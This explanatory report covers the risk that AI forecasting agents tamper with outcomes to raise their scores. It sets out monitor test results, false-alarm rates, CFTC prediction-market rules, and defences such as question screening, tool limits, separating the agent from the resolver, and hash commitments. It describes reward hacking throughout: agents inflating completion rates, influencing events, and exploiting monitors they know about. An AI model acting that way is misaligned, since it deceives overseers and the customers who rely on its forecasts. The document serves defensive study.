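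The models did worse on a cheat that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned. Scripted agents added orders from outside the task to their list and completed those, which raised the share marked complete. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly, but it flagged none of the first five cases and none of 25 more. Llama, working from the logs alone, flagged all 25 of the later cases and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar. But in every explanation, it wrongly described the agent as removing orders rather than adding them.

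This is a serious weakness for forecasting, where tampering may also look like extra work. A monitor could correctly report that the agent had sent the engineer useful advice, but miss that the advice made the bridge more likely to open on time. Kezendirane suggests asking the monitor to recalculate the score without the questionable action, but has not tested this. For a forecaster, the monitor would have to estimate whether the bridge would have opened on time anyway, because nobody can observe what would have happened in June without the advice.

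False alarms would be a problem too. If 16 of FutureWorld's 2,000 daily attempts involved tampering, a monitor as accurate as Gemini would catch about ten of them. It would also raise about 57 false alarms if it flagged honest forecasts as often as it flagged honest failures in the test.

In one test on code that Kezendirane summarizes, comparing examples side by side raised the best model's detection rate from 45% to 63%. A developer using GRPO could make similar comparisons, because GRPO already produces several attempts at each question. Kezendirane also summarizes research in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity. An agent that follows a question for weeks could easily produce a log that long.

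Monitors also became less reliable when the agent knew about them. If the developer lowers the reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm, training will favour whatever tampering the monitor misses. It is safer to use some monitors only for auditing and keep their outputs out of the reward.

### Screening the questions

Prevention starts with avoiding questions that are easy to rig. The US regulator of prediction markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), already requires exchanges to list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation". Exchanges certify their own contracts and need to notify the CFTC only one business day before listing them. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for public comment, reports that exchanges certified about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, compared with about five a year from 2006 to 2020. It also asks how to decide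 whether a contract is readily susceptible to manipulation, so the standard does not yet provide a clear test.

The clearest guidance concerns who controls the outcome. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* describes a staff advisory that treats contracts, such as bets on injuries or referees' decisions, as riskier when one person or a small group can determine the outcome. That standard would have raised doubts about bets on the pitches in the Clase case and the words on Coinbase's earnings call.

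In December 2026, the CFTC approved a rule that adds a closer review for contracts involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) explains that the CFTC will weigh the risk of manipulation and weaknesses in settlement against benefits such as useful price information. If the CFTC issues no order within the review period, normally 90 days, the exchange may keep the contract. A US exchange's contract on the capture of Myrnohrad would face this review, but one on the temperature in Paris would not. According to the June proposal in the Federal Register (2026), contracts outside the special review must still meet the general standard on manipulation.

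A developer can apply a similar standard to each question, but should judge it by what its own agent can do:

| Question | An easy way to influence the answer | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Will an airport thermometer record 22°C? | Pay someone to warm it | Use the median of several stations |
| Will a speaker say "Banana" on a call? | Write to the speaker | Leave it out if the agent can send messages |
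| Will Bitcoin rise over five minutes? | Trade Bitcoin | Use an average price and give the agent no trading account |
| Will the bridge open by 30 June? | Write to the engineer | Ask only agents limited to research |

Strict screening would remove many of the questions people most want answered, such as those about decisions that judges, ministers and chief executives make alone or in small groups. A forecaster that never trained on such decisions might predict them badly. The developer would do better to keep these questions and take away the tools the agent could use to influence the decisions.

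### Limiting tools, readers and contact with the resolver

An agent that can only read has few ways to tamper, but web access isn't always read-only. Opening a specially written web address can submit a form or cast a vote in an online poll. Giving the agent stored copies of pages instead prevents this, though the copies may be out of date.

If users also need an agent that can act, the operator can use two agents. The first does research and forecasts. The second sends messages and makes purchases for the user, but it doesn't see the first agent's questions or receive any reward for the first agent's scores. The operator would also have to stop the two agents from exchanging information.

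Withholding tools doesn't stop a forecast from influencing people who read it. In an example from Arun, several AI companies ask a shared forecaster whether their competitors will remain cautious about releasing new systems. It predicts that they won't, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast comes true. Tracing the agent's actions would reveal nothing, because it only answered the question.

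Keeping forecasts private until the question resolves prevents this, but private forecasts can't help anyone make a decision in the meantime. They also make it easier for a developer to change a bad forecast afterwards. To prevent that, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the forecast but doesn't reveal it, and release the forecast later for others to check. The developer has to add secret random text to the forecast before computing the hash. Otherwise, an outsider could compute the hash of every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

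Separating the agent from the resolver would make it much harder for the agent to argue for a false ruling. The resolver should not see the forecast, the agent should not know who the resolver is or be able to contact them, and the two should not share memory or files. This separation would not stop the agent from influencing the event or the official source.

During training, limiting the agent's questions and tools is a better first defence than detection, because the developer chooses both. Detection matters more once customers use the agent for work that requires email or money. Operators can also use detection to test whether the limits work. If an agent that supposedly can only read forecasts unlikely events and too many of them happen, the operator may have overlooked a way for it to influence events.

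### Who would want to look

A developer that investigates tampering pays for the audit and may end up with a worse score. If it doesn't investigate, its agent seems more accurate, ranks higher on benchmarks and is easier to sell. A team with no intent to deceive can still accept good results without asking why so many unlikely predictions came true.

Customers can't be relied on to detect tampering, because they usually judge a forecaster by the same official outcomes that the agent may have corrupted. An insurer might notice false rulings if they didn't match its own losses, but it would see no mismatch if the agent had caused the events.

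Developers have some reasons to care whether their agents tamper. An agent that owes its score to tampering will disappoint customers who ask about events it can't influence, though less so if it also forecasts well. A public scandal could also cost the developer more than an audit, but this is a weaker reason for a developer that expects nobody to find out.

A new US rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with changes to reporting from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This could help investigators find the person behind a winning account. But an agent that trades through its operator's account would probably appear under the operator's name, and one that only receives a training score would not appear at all. An exchange's legal duty to watch for manipulation doesn't give it access to an AI company's logs.

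Benchmark organizers, large customers and rival developers have more reason than the developer to expose a false score, but they can't see the logs. A large customer could require access in its contract. A benchmark organizer could choose the withheld questions itself, so that the developer can't pick a favorable comparison.

Auditors should fix the cut-offs before seeing the results. Kezendirane did this, and two ideas that had looked promising in pilot tests then failed. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Customers could pay the auditor jointly instead, though they would first have to persuade the developer to share its logs.
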